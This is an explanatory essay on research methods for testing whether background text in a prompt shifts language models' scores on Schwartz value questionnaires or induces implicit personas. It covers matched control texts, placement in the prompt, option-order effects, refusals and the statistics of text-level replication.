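# Do a language model's survey answers change with the background in its prompt? Testing for value shifts and for implicit personas

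## Value questionnaires and what a prompt can change

A value questionnaire measures how much a person cares about different goals in life, such as tradition, power or the welfare of others. Psychologists built these questionnaires for people, but researchers have recently also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reported the scores as the models' values. A model receives the questions in a prompt, the text it works from when it replies. The prompt can also include other text, such as a news story, a job description or a role to play. The scores can change when that other text changes, and interpreting the change takes some work.

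In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a musical genre before every question and had a March 2023 version of ChatGPT answer. They did not tell the model to be a gospel singer or to care about tradition, but it scored higher on tradition and lower on stimulation (the value of novelty and excitement) after the paragraph on gospel than after the one on jazz. Both differences were more than two standard deviations, calculated across fifty shuffles of the order of the answer options.

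GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as goals that apply across situations, guide how people choose and judge, and differ in relative importance. The gospel result would be a change of values in this sense only if tradition rose relative to the other goals, the questions meant the same after either paragraph, and the same respondent answered both times. The new order would also have to last after the talk of music ended and show in what the model does elsewhere. Two sets of questionnaire answers establish few of these conditions.

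In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use terms like "value" for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without making any claim about an inner state. That seems sensible, but even by that definition, a pattern that lasts only while one paragraph is in the prompt is a weak candidate for a value.

### The portraits and the circle

The gospel case used Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item is a portrait, one or two sentences about a person and what matters to them. One portrait for the value of stimulation describes someone who looks for adventures and likes to take risks, and one for power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository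 of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the approach is indirect because people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with someone else, even if they have never put those values into words.

An early form of the Portrait Values Questionnaire has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey long used a short form with 21. Both yield scores for ten values. The revised form has 57 portraits and splits the ten values into nineteen narrower ones.

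| Group | Value | What it prizes | Narrower values in the revised form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Dependability, caring |
| | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint, not upsetting others or breaking norms | Interpersonal, rules |
| | Tradition | Customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
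| | Security | Safety and stability | Societal, personal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Resources, dominance |
| | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Action, thought |

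The revised form also adds humility and face (one's public image), which fall on the borders between groups. Hedonism overlaps with self-enhancement too, though researchers usually count it under openness.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, someone who gains power often gains success by the same move. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism. GESIS reports that in the 2012 European Social Survey data for Germany, power and achievement correlated at .98 and power and universalism at −.20. These scores were uncentred, and a general habit of giving high ratings pulls all such correlations upward. The nineteen-value version has also held up in large samples. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a Chinese translation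 to 9,590 people and found that it measured the nineteen values and the four groups consistently.

The circle gives a first check on any shift. If tradition really becomes more important to a respondent, neighbouring values should tend to rise with it and opposite values should fall. The gospel case fits this pattern fairly well. Conformity and security were also higher after gospel than after jazz, while stimulation, self-direction and hedonism were lower. The model's answers therefore moved as a more traditional person's would, rather than at random, but the same pattern would appear if the model had started answering as a more traditional person.

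Schwartz's questionnaires deliberately name no setting because he takes basic values to hold across situations. He allows that people's priorities at work or at home may vary around their general ones, and researchers can measure these setting-specific priorities by rewording the instructions. Background text in a prompt can introduce a setting even when nobody intended to measure values in it.

Ye and colleagues find that Schwartz's theory is the most widely used in research on the values of models, but researchers also use several other instruments. The World Values Survey places respondents between traditional and secular-rational values, and between survival and self-expression. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Political Compass Test places respondents on an economic left–right axis and a social axis from authoritarian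 to libertarian.

### Raw scores and centred scores

The raw score for a value is the average rating of its portraits. Respondents differ in how freely they say "like me", however, so raw scores mix what a respondent values with how that respondent uses the scale. The usual correction subtracts the respondent's average over all items:

$$c_v = \bar{x}_v - \bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}_v$ is the average rating of the portraits for value $v$, $\bar{x}$ is the average rating of all the portraits, and $c_v$ is the centred score. The respondent's value profile is the set of these scores, interpreted by their relative order.

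In an invented example, a model scores 5.2 on benevolence and 2.4 on power, and its average over all items is 4.0. Subtracting the average gives centred scores of +1.2 and −1.6. If adding a cheerful paragraph to the prompt raises every rating by 0.4, benevolence rises to 5.6, power to 2.8 and the average to 4.4. The centred scores, and therefore the profile, stay the same.

Something like this happens with real models. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-portrait form to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, and ChatGPT had the highest ratings in all four groups. Read raw, that would mean ChatGPT cares more than the other two about novelty and about custom, about dominance and about everybody's welfare. The duller explanation is that ChatGPT gives higher ratings. (Segerer's regression allows for this with a separate term for each model.)

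Centring can lower a value's score even when none of its ratings fall. This can happen when a value is already near the top of the scale. If benevolence stands at 5.8, it can rise by only 0.2, so a prompt that raises the other ratings by 0.4 lowers its centred score by nearly 0.2. It can also happen because centring subtracts the overall average, so one centred score can rise only if others fall. In the 21-portrait form, two items measure tradition. If both rise by one point, the overall average rises by 2/21 and the centred score of every other value drops by about 0.1. These drops are acceptable if the claim is about relative importance, but it would be misleading to report that the prompt made the model care less about benevolence.

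GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and for relating values to other variables, and raw scores for studying how the items relate to one another, as in factor models. It also warns that the European Social Survey's 21-portrait form codes "very much like me" as 1, so analysts have to reverse the answers before a high score means high importance.

### System prompt and user message

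A chat model receives its prompt in labelled parts. The system prompt, or system message, comes first and usually contains the developer's standing instructions, such as the product's purpose, the tone to take and sometimes a role to play. The user message contains what the user types. A questionnaire normally goes in the user message, and background text can go in either.

In the gospel case, Kovač and colleagues put the paragraph in the user message, followed by the instructions, one portrait and the six answer options. Such a paragraph is a background prime, meaning text that gives the model information without telling it who to be. In a separate experiment, they used a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a stated person or kind of person. The system message told the model it was an AI expert in a genre. The model also scored comparatively high on tradition when told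 it was a gospel expert.

An instruction can have a different effect in the system message than in the user message, even with the same wording. Kovač and colleagues told models that they were a person who attached extreme importance to certain values. They then measured how far the scores on those values exceeded the scores on the others, with all scores rescaled to a 0–1 range. For the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the gap was 0.68 with the instruction in the system message and 0.64 with it in the user message. For the June version, the gaps were 0.68 and 0.55. The researchers suspect that further training on human feedback had shifted some control to the system message. Across the 16 models they tested, no placement was consistently best.

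These models are old and the instructions were persona prompts, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much placement matters for a news paragraph in a current system. They are still reason enough to keep placement fixed. If one version of the prompt has its background text in the system prompt and another has different text in the user message, we can't tell whether the text or its placement changed the scores.

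### Three readings of a model's answers

Much of the early work treated the model as an individual with a value profile, and a completed questionnaire as that individual's answers. On this view, the gospel result is either measurement error or a strangely easy change in the model's values.

Other researchers treat a language model as a population of respondents. In their view, the model can imitate many different respondents because it learned from text by many people, and a prompt picks out one of them. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) treated each conversation as one simulated person. They gave six models the 57-portrait form 300 times under each kind of prompt and compared the results with data from 53,472 people. With the bare instructions, the conversations did not resemble a human sample. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person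 who holds a particular value, both the ranking of the values and the correlations between them came close to the human ones.

Kovač and colleagues propose viewing a language model as a superposition of perspectives. They define a perspective as a context from which the model simulates behaviour. It need not belong to a person. A machine-written log file has one, and so does a program with thousands of contributors. They hold that any use of a model induces some perspective. The baseline prompt, which contains only the questionnaire and its instructions, is therefore a useful point of comparison, but on their account the answers it yields are no closer to the model's real values than the answers after the gospel paragraph.

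The gospel result is evidence against picturing a language model as a steady individual, at least for the model tested. It doesn't show whether a population or a set of perspectives is the better description, because a traditional respondent and a gospel-flavoured context would produce much the same ratings. A metaphor that fits any shift also gains little support from one more. It is more useful as a reminder to ask which respondent a given prompt has elicited.

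### Four questions to keep apart

Suppose a researcher runs the questionnaire under two conditions (two versions of the prompt) and the scores differ. This raises four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

1. Did the answers move? Ratings vary with the order of the answer options and, in many set-ups, from one run to the next. The gap between conditions has to be larger than the gaps that turn up when nothing of interest has changed.

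2. Did the values move? In the invented example every answer moved and the profile did not. A shift in values has to show in the centred scores.

3. Did the questionnaire keep its meaning? One tradition portrait in the 21-item form describes a person who follows the customs of their religion or family. Straight after a paragraph on gospel, a model might rate how well that portrait fits the topic. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the property that items relate to the underlying value in the same way in every condition. It is hard to secure even among people. Researchers comparing countries on the 21-portrait form could separate only seven values, and one set of tests on those seven still fell short of what a comparison of averages requires, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

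4. Who was answering? Every portrait calls for a comparison with "me", and a model has some latitude about who that is. In Segerer's study DeepSeek gave low ratings to portraits of ambitious people and explained, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini, on a similar point, settled on "a little like me", on the grounds that its developers do measure its performance. Background text may also suggest a respondent whom nobody named, an implicit persona. If the gospel paragraph led ChatGPT to answer as a churchgoer, the two sets of scores belong to two different respondents, and the gap between them is no evidence that either one changed.

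## Writing the prompt conditions to be compared

The gospel comparison didn't show whether the model's values had shifted or the model had answered as a different persona. This is partly because two encyclopedia paragraphs on different genres differ in topic, length, tone, and the people and places they mention, and any of these differences could have changed the scores. A researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one feature at a time between conditions.

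### A ladder of conditions

The table lists seven conditions, from a prompt with no background text to one that specifies a respondent. The value under study is tradition, so most of the samples concern a harvest procession. Every condition ends with the same questionnaire.

| Condition | Sample text | What it adds | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Questionnaire and instructions only | |
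| Inert text | One county holds a gravel deposit that is several metres deep. The council will decide this year whether to measure it. | Some text before the questions | Baseline |
| Topical information | One county holds a harvest procession that is several generations old. The council will decide this year whether to continue it. | A topic near the value | Inert text |
| Addressed information | Your county holds a harvest procession that is several generations old. The council will decide this year whether to continue it. | A tie between the topic and the reader | Topical information |
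| Task context | You are writing a news article and need an answer to the question below. | A job to do while answering | The same sentence about "somebody" |
| User facts | The user lives in a small county and walks in its harvest procession. | Facts about who is asking | The same sentence about "a stranger" |
| Persona prompt | Answer as a person who lives in a small county and walks in its harvest procession. | An instruction about who to be | User facts |

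Inert text has no evident bearing on the values measured. If scores after the gravel text differ from the baseline, any text may be enough to move them, and only the difference between the gravel and procession scores can be due to the procession. Changing one word, from "One county" to "Your county", gives the respondent a home and a local custom. A milder version, "As you may know, one county holds...", addresses the respondent without placing them in the county, and could be a separate condition.

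The remaining conditions leave out the news about processions, because a prompt can set a task or a persona without it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied task contexts by having models choose between countries, or between outcomes such as lives saved and money gained, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line above the question named the setting, and a line after the options told the model to reason within it. They point out that a task also determines the writing's formality, its audience and whether it uses the first person, as a vlog script must. If a model's choices differ between the news and vlog conditions, we can't tell which of these features mattered.

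Facts about the user are probably the hardest condition to interpret. A model might rate tradition higher because it is tailoring its answers to the user, or because it is answering as if the user's description applied to itself. Using the same sentence to describe a stranger shows whether it matters that the facts are about the user, but it does not separate those two explanations.

Persona prompts can be very short. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put "You are from China" or "You are from the USA" in the system message before a moral questionnaire, or left the line empty. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gave only a title and a surname from one of five ethnic groups. These names did not significantly change scores on a questionnaire about seeking gains and avoiding losses, so naming a respondent does not guarantee an effect.

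Researchers often compare a persona prompt directly with the baseline. In the table's example, that comparison would mix the effect of telling the model to be somebody with the effect of mentioning a procession. The user-facts condition also mentions the procession, so the persona prompt differs from it mainly in whose life the sentence describes.

### The pronoun study as a model

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, show how tight such comparisons can be. Their task was pronoun choice, not a value survey. A model read a sentence such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash" and filled the blank with "she" or "he". Nothing in the sentence indicates the customer's gender. Each sentence appeared in five settings:

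- unprimed, with nothing before it
- after "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair"
- after the same sentence with "he" in place of "she"
- after "The sky is blue"
- after "North is south"

The two primes about the repair differ in one word, which refers to the technician and so carries no information about the customer. If the choice for the customer differs between them by more than chance, that word caused the difference. The two unrelated sentences are null primes, which show how much any preceding sentence affects a model's choice. Kumar and colleagues also reversed the order of the two answer options in half of the runs.

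In all five models tested, the technician's pronoun shifted the choice of pronoun for the customer, generally towards the same gender. The null primes had a smaller effect on average, except in Llama 3.1 8B. For that model, a researcher who compared only against the unprimed setting would have attributed to the pronoun an effect that a null prime such as "The sky is blue" could also produce.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether a prime merely tilts each answer, as it would if the models tended to repeat the last pronoun. They took 180 pairs of sentences and let each sentence serve once as the prime and once as the target. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the pronouns in the two sentences, coded +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine. Angle brackets denote averages, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two orders of the sentences. The measure is

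$$\Delta C = \left|\langle X_1X_2\rangle_{o_1} - \langle X_1X_2\rangle_{o_2}\right| - \left(\left|\langle X_1\rangle_{o_1} - \langle X_1\rangle_{o_2}\right| + \left|\langle X_2\rangle_{o_1} - \langle X_2\rangle_{o_2}\right|\right)$$

The first term is the change in how far the two pronouns agree when the order reverses. The subtracted terms in the bracket are the changes in each pronoun on its own. A positive result means that the answers depend on context in a way those separate changes can't explain, and Kumar and colleagues call this dependence irreducible. The share of pairs showing it ranged from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4, with the other three models in between. A pair counted if it passed under either order of the answer options, and that order made a large difference. For GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs passed with the masculine option first, compared with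 3% with the feminine option first.

This suggests a precaution, though it doesn't establish that ratings of tradition depend on context in the same way. Schwartz's portraits come in a male and a female version, and Rozen and colleagues used each in half of their runs. A study whose background texts mention people should do the same within every condition, so that the pronouns in the text don't match those in the portraits more often in one condition than in another.

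The null primes are the weaker part of the design. "The sky is blue" has four words and mentions no people, while the repair primes have ten words and mention two. The gap between the two kinds of prime therefore reflects length and subject matter as well as the pronoun. A ten-word sentence about two other people, with no pronoun, would have been a closer match.

### Matching and varying the texts

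The gravel text in the table matches the procession text as closely as possible. Both have 21 words and the same sentence structure, both mention a county and a council, and neither expresses praise or regret. Tone needs as much care as length because a cheerful paragraph might raise every rating. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, took a similar precaution in an experiment on false advice about exam questions, where one control was a paragraph of everyday sentences with about as many words as the persuasive paragraph.

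Even a well-matched inert text may affect the answers. A text about a gravel deposit could suggest quarrying jobs, or damage to nature, which falls under universalism. A single text about a procession also has incidental details that could affect the answers. Kovač and colleagues used one paragraph per genre, so their result is about one paragraph on gospel and one on jazz, and extending it to the genres themselves is an assumption. Writing many texts for each condition lets the effects of incidental details average out. The number of texts a study needs depends on how much the scores vary from text to text.

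The set should include at least one text expected to move the scores in the opposite direction. For tradition, it could be: "One county holds a robotics contest that is several months old. The council will decide this year whether to continue it." If the procession text raises the tradition score and the contest text lowers it, both relative to the gravel text, the direction of the shift depends on the content. If both raise it, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a community event under threat. The researcher should write down the expected directions before collecting answers, because almost any pattern can look reasonable afterwards.

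Everything except the background text has to stay the same, including the instructions, portraits, rating scale and answer format. Kovač and colleagues found that presenting the same portraits as C++ code instead of chat lowered benevolence, universalism and self-direction. Schelb and colleagues' software stores the questionnaire, prompt template and persona separately, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the 57-portrait questionnaire, each persona has its own field in the prompt, and a version without a persona serves as the baseline. The background text should also avoid the questionnaire's own phrases. For example, the portraits use the phrase "important to", so if the background calls the procession "important to" the county, a higher rating might only reflect the shared wording.

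Models can also answer different questions under different conditions. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, five of the twenty models refused some World Values Survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in every run without a persona. More models answered these questions when given a persona. If a model answers some questions only with a persona, its average answers with and without the persona will cover different sets of questions.

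Mixing the prompt conditions in random order within one collection period keeps changes to the deployed models from being mistaken for effects of the prompt. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two matched versions of their instructions, one in April 2026 and the other in June. They acknowledge that the differences in results may partly reflect changes to the models in between.

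### Placement in the prompt

Placement has to stay fixed within a comparison, but a study can repeat the whole comparison with a different placement. Moving a text from the system message to the end of the user message changes both which labelled part of the prompt holds the text and whether it comes before or after the question. Ni separates these changes by testing the text at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, and after the answer options. The text comes before the question in the first two placements, so a difference between them must be due to the labelled part.

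In the one model Ni tested, Qwen3.5-27B, the position of the added text mattered far more than whether it was in the system or user message. Moving it between the system message and the top of the user message changed the error rate by only a few points. A note that only named a wrong answer led to errors on 10.9% of questions when it was in the system message and 21.7% when it came after the answer options. When the note also gave a false argument, the pattern reversed, with errors on 67.2% of questions when it was at the top of the user message and 40.4% when it came after the options. These were factual questions that the model otherwise almost never got wrong, so the figures may not carry over to value ratings, which have no correct answer.

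Other experiments found larger effects from placing text in the system prompt rather than the user message. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving a block of rules for an essay from the system prompt to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. *Position is Power* (2025), which is more relevant to facts about the user, compares how six commercial models described demographic groups when the prompt specified the audience. Negative sentiment varied more between audiences when the audience was specified in the system prompt than in the user prompt, and the gap tended to be larger in larger models.

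It would be unwise, then, to pick one placement and assume that the result holds for the other. A study can cross placement with content, running both the procession text and the gravel text in each place. With $c_v$ for the centred score on value $v$, the quantity of interest is

$$\left[c_v(\text{procession}) - c_v(\text{gravel})\right]_{\text{system}} - \left[c_v(\text{procession}) - c_v(\text{gravel})\right]_{\text{user}}$$

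Suppose the procession text raises the tradition score by 0.5 over the gravel text in the system message, and by 0.2 at the top of the user message. The difference, 0.3, is how much more the procession text raises the score when it is in the system message. Subtracting the gravel scores removes any effect that placement has on all texts equally.

### How information picks up a role

A text can suggest a particular kind of respondent even if its writer only meant to supply facts. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, use prices to demonstrate the general problem. They had GPT-4o mini play a shopper, varied the stated price of 40 products and asked it to fill in details the prompt left blank. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. An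 experiment on price needs all of these to stay constant. But in ordinary life a high price is evidence about the shop and its other prices, and a model trained on human text learns such associations.

A paragraph about a procession can be evidence about its readers in the same way. This prime has several features that invite the inference:

> Here in County Clare, we have walked in the harvest procession since I was a girl. You know what we lose if the council cancels it.

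The narrator is a woman who grew up with the custom. The setting is Ireland, which adds whatever the model associates with the country. "You know" addresses the reader as a neighbour, and the passage seems to be written for local people who already care about the procession. A model continuing this passage has many cues to answer as a traditional person, though nobody asked it to. The rewrite removes one feature at a time.

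1. Remove the first-person narration: "Here in County Clare, people have walked in the harvest procession for generations. You know what the county loses if the council cancels it."
2. Remove the second-person address: "In County Clare, people have walked in the harvest procession for generations. The county loses a great deal if the council cancels it."
3. Remove the named place: "In one county, people have walked in a harvest procession for generations. The county loses a great deal if the council cancels it."
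4. Remove the implied audience, which survives in the plea about loss: "One county holds a harvest procession that is several generations old. The council will decide this year whether to continue it."

The last version is the topical text from the table. The intermediate versions are also useful, because if the scores drop sharply between two of them, the feature removed at that step probably caused much of the effect. Even the final version may suggest a reader of local news, so the rewrite reduces the risk of an implicit persona but doesn't rule it out. Tests for an implicit persona come after data collection.

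A researcher could also state the reader's age, home and religion so that the model has nothing left to fill in, but this is a less promising fix. Gui and Toubia found that specifying the shopper's demographics improved their simulated demand curves but did not fully correct them. They also warn that a detail in the prompt can influence the model's decision more than it would a real shopper's. In a value study, the added details would turn the prompt into a persona prompt.

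Their preferred remedy is to tell the model how the experiment works, including that the price varies by design. Here, the prompt could say that the researcher chose the paragraph at random. This might stop the model from treating the paragraph as a clue about the respondent, but it might also lead the model to guess which answer the researcher expects. Gui and Toubia tested the remedy on simulated consumers, so for value questionnaires it is better treated as an extra condition than as a standard instruction.

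### Whether a neutral baseline exists

A bare questionnaire is still a recognisable situation, even though it looks neutral without background text. Psychological questionnaires and discussions of them are common in published text, and a model may respond to the portraits as somebody taking a test would. Trhlik and colleagues found that, without a task, the reasoning their models wrote before choosing was formal, essay-like and more hedged than in any other condition. They conclude that this condition is one more context, and often an outlier among the five. Kovač and colleagues similarly claim that every prompt induces some perspective.

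Published baselines also differ. In Haslett and colleagues' version of the World Values Survey, the system message without a persona still reads "This is a global study of what people value in life." Shao and colleagues' standard instructions are much longer and include rules on how an AI should apply the questions to itself, what stance to take and how to stay safe. Both are reasonable ways to get usable answers, but a shift measured from one baseline may not match a shift measured from the other.

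The main claims can rest on comparisons between matched texts, which don't require a neutral starting point. An example is the claim that the procession text raised tradition relative to the gravel text. The average over many inert texts is also a more reliable baseline than the bare questionnaire, because it depends less on how the model reacts to one particular situation.

The bare questionnaire still belongs in the study, because many published value scores come from something close to it and the results would otherwise be hard to compare with earlier work. Running two or three versions of it, for instance with and without a sentence introducing the survey, shows how much the supposedly neutral baseline scores change with small differences in wording. If those scores differ from each other as much as they differ from the scores with the procession text, a shift from any one baseline means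 little.

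## Collecting answers and telling a shift from noise

The way a researcher asks the questions and records the replies can change the scores, even when the background texts are well matched. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. When they listed the four answer options without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers. In most of the unusable replies the researchers checked by hand, the model said that an AI has no opinions. Adding an instruction to pick one option brought the GPT-3.5 models to at least 80% usable answers but barely affected GPT-4. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped giving usable answers when the prompt added that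 somebody would lose their job.

Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten minimal ways. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. For 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under some of the ten wordings and disagreed under others.

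Newer models seem less sensitive to rewording, although the evidence comes from a different kind of task. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models changed fewer than 9% of their clinical decisions on average when the researchers paraphrased the cases, compared with 3% when they ran the same cases again. The models stayed consistent even when they weren't instructed to choose. Small rates of change can still matter in a value study. If 6% of ratings moved one point in the same direction, the average would move by 0.06, and many shifts of interest are only a few times larger.

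### One portrait per call or the whole questionnaire

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to present a questionnaire: asking each question in a fresh conversation, asking the questions one after another in the same conversation, or putting them all in one message. The researchers tested these on 10.8 million simulated answers to questions about how warmly people feel towards various groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the spread of answers within each demographic group was about 8% closer to real survey data with one message than with separate conversations, but the error for individual respondents barely changed. Among smaller models, the best method varied from model to model.

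Researchers testing for value shifts don't need to match human data, but they do need to know what else the model has read before each answer. If each portrait is given in a separate conversation, it directly follows the background text and no answer can influence another. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier ratings become part of the prompt. If a text on a harvest procession raises the first tradition rating, the model may then rate later tradition portraits highly for consistency with that rating, so a small initial effect can spread. Each question also puts more text between the background and the next answer.

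Separate conversations are therefore the cleaner default, even though they cost more. Shao and colleagues sent each of their 157 items as a separate request with no history. Answers from a shared conversation are usable, but together they count as one observation because the ratings are not independent.

### Order of options and items

Models often prefer an answer because of its position. Kreutner and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families kept their most common answer when the prompt changed. On value and opinion questions, the share was 0.888 across paraphrases of the instructions but only 0.328 across different orders of the options. A model that always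 picked whichever of four options came first would score 0.25 if the options rotated through every position. The paper doesn't name the model versions, so it's hard to say how far these results apply to current models.

If answer options always appear in the same order, a model's preference for a position can look like a value. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured cultural values with scenarios that offer two acceptable actions, and scored how often a model picked the action at one end of a value scale. They could identify that action automatically in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of them, so a model that tended to choose the second option would score high whatever its values. They kept the order fixed because a pilot had found no substantial order effect, but they acknowledge that the pilot's records don't include its sample size or effect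 sizes.

For Schwartz's portraits, the simplest remedy is to list the answer options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all" in half the runs of every condition, and in reverse in the other half. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses these two versions for the 40-portrait form. Using the same mix in every condition removes any position effect that is equally strong in all of them. But a model probably relies on position more when it has no clear answer, and a background text may affect how clear the answer is. A study should therefore report the difference between conditions for each order as well as overall.

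The order of the portraits matters only if they appear in the same conversation. In that case, the researcher can draw several random orders and use the same ones in every condition.

### Temperature and repeats

The temperature setting controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature zero, the model in principle always picks the most probable next word. But Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting gave 80 different replies because of how the servers grouped requests.

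Temperature zero removes most of the noise, but it can hide or exaggerate a shift. Suppose a model rates a portrait 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise. If a background text raises that probability to 0.9, the average rating rises from 4.6 to 4.9, but at temperature zero the model answers 5 both times and the shift disappears. If the probability instead rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the average rises by only 0.1, but at temperature zero the rating jumps by a full point. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that results on the World Values Survey were significantly affected by the choice between sampling and always taking the most probable word, and by the choice between asking for an answer directly and asking for reasoning first.

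It is usually better to sample at the temperature people use in practice, repeat each prompt and average the answers. However, repeats only reduce sampling noise. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) points out that when models grade other models' work, agreement across repeated runs of one prompt measures sampling noise, and only varied phrasings can show whether the grades depend on the wording. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

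### Written answers, refusals and missing ratings

With some models, a researcher can read the probability of each answer option directly, which gives the whole distribution of answers in one call without sampling noise. But the option most likely to be the first word of the reply often differs from the answer the model then writes. According to the research reviewed in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), this mismatch is larger in models that are worse at following instructions, and written answers change less when the options are reordered. Commercial services also rarely provide the probabilities. Researchers therefore usually collect written answers, as Schelb and colleagues do.

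Written answers need a program that converts them to ratings. All six options on Schwartz's scale contain the words "like me", so a program that searches only for that phrase could not tell the options apart. Asking for a fixed format helps. When Schelb and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, the share of replies that their rule-based program could not match to an option fell from 1.99% to 1.17%. A sample of the conversions in every condition is also worth checking by hand, because some background texts may lead to longer replies that are harder to read.

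Refusals are common on some questionnaires, even in recent models. Shao and colleagues gave nine models several psychological questionnaires and got no valid answer to 13% of items after up to five attempts each. The rate was 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also varied by topic and was 27% for items on loyalty but below 3.4% for items on dominance.

Retrying can hide how often a model declines to answer. A model that declines a question 80% of the time still has a 67% chance of answering at least once in five attempts. The refusal rate on the first attempt is therefore worth reporting for each condition.

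Missing ratings can also create an apparent shift. Suppose a model declines 10% of the tradition ratings in one condition, and the ratings it does give average 4.0. On a scale from 1 to 6, the complete average could be anywhere from 3.7 to 4.2, so the missing ratings alone could explain a difference of 0.15 from another condition. The researcher can repeat the comparison using only the portraits that the model rated in both conditions. If the conclusion changes, the refusals are part of the result and should be reported with the shift.

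Requiring the model to answer every question avoids missing data, but the ratings may not match what the model would say if it were free to decline. The instruction that requires an answer should at least have the same wording in every condition. Running part of the study without that instruction shows whether the shift depends on it.

### Changes to the model during collection

A company may update a model while a study is under way. Recording the exact model identifier, as Shao and colleagues did, helps trace such updates but doesn't guarantee that the deployed system stayed the same.

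They ran the first version of their instructions in April and the second in June. Repeating the April version on a subset of items in June would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of any model update. If its scores had not changed, an update would be an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two versions. Repeating a small set of prompts at the start, middle and end of a study can reveal an update partway through, even when the study runs its conditions in random order.

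### Count texts, not runs

The researcher centres the ratings within each run and then averages them for each text. The difference between conditions needs an interval that shows how far it might vary by chance, and the width of that interval depends heavily on what counts as one observation.

An invented study has ten procession texts, ten gravel texts and 20 runs per text. The centred tradition score is on average 0.15 higher after the procession texts than after the gravel texts. Within each condition, the standard deviation is 0.30 between texts and 0.20 between runs of the same text.

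If the researcher treats the 200 runs per condition as independent, each run has a variance of 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.13. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.13}{200}} \approx 0.036, \qquad t = \frac{0.15}{0.036} \approx 4.2$$

That looks like overwhelming evidence, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. But the 20 runs of one text all share its incidental details, so they are not independent. The average score of a text has a variance of 0.30² + 0.20²/20 = 0.092, and there are only ten texts per condition:

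$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.092}{10}} \approx 0.136, \qquad t = \frac{0.15}{0.136} \approx 1.1$$

The 95% interval now runs from about −0.14 to 0.44. Another ten texts of each kind could easily give no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction.

Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication, and the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives its size:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

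Here $n$ is the number of runs per text and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between texts. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.09/0.13, or about 0.69, so the design effect is about 14. The 200 runs therefore carry about as much information about the condition as 14 independent runs. A standard error calculated as if all 200 were independent is too small by a factor of √14, or nearly four.

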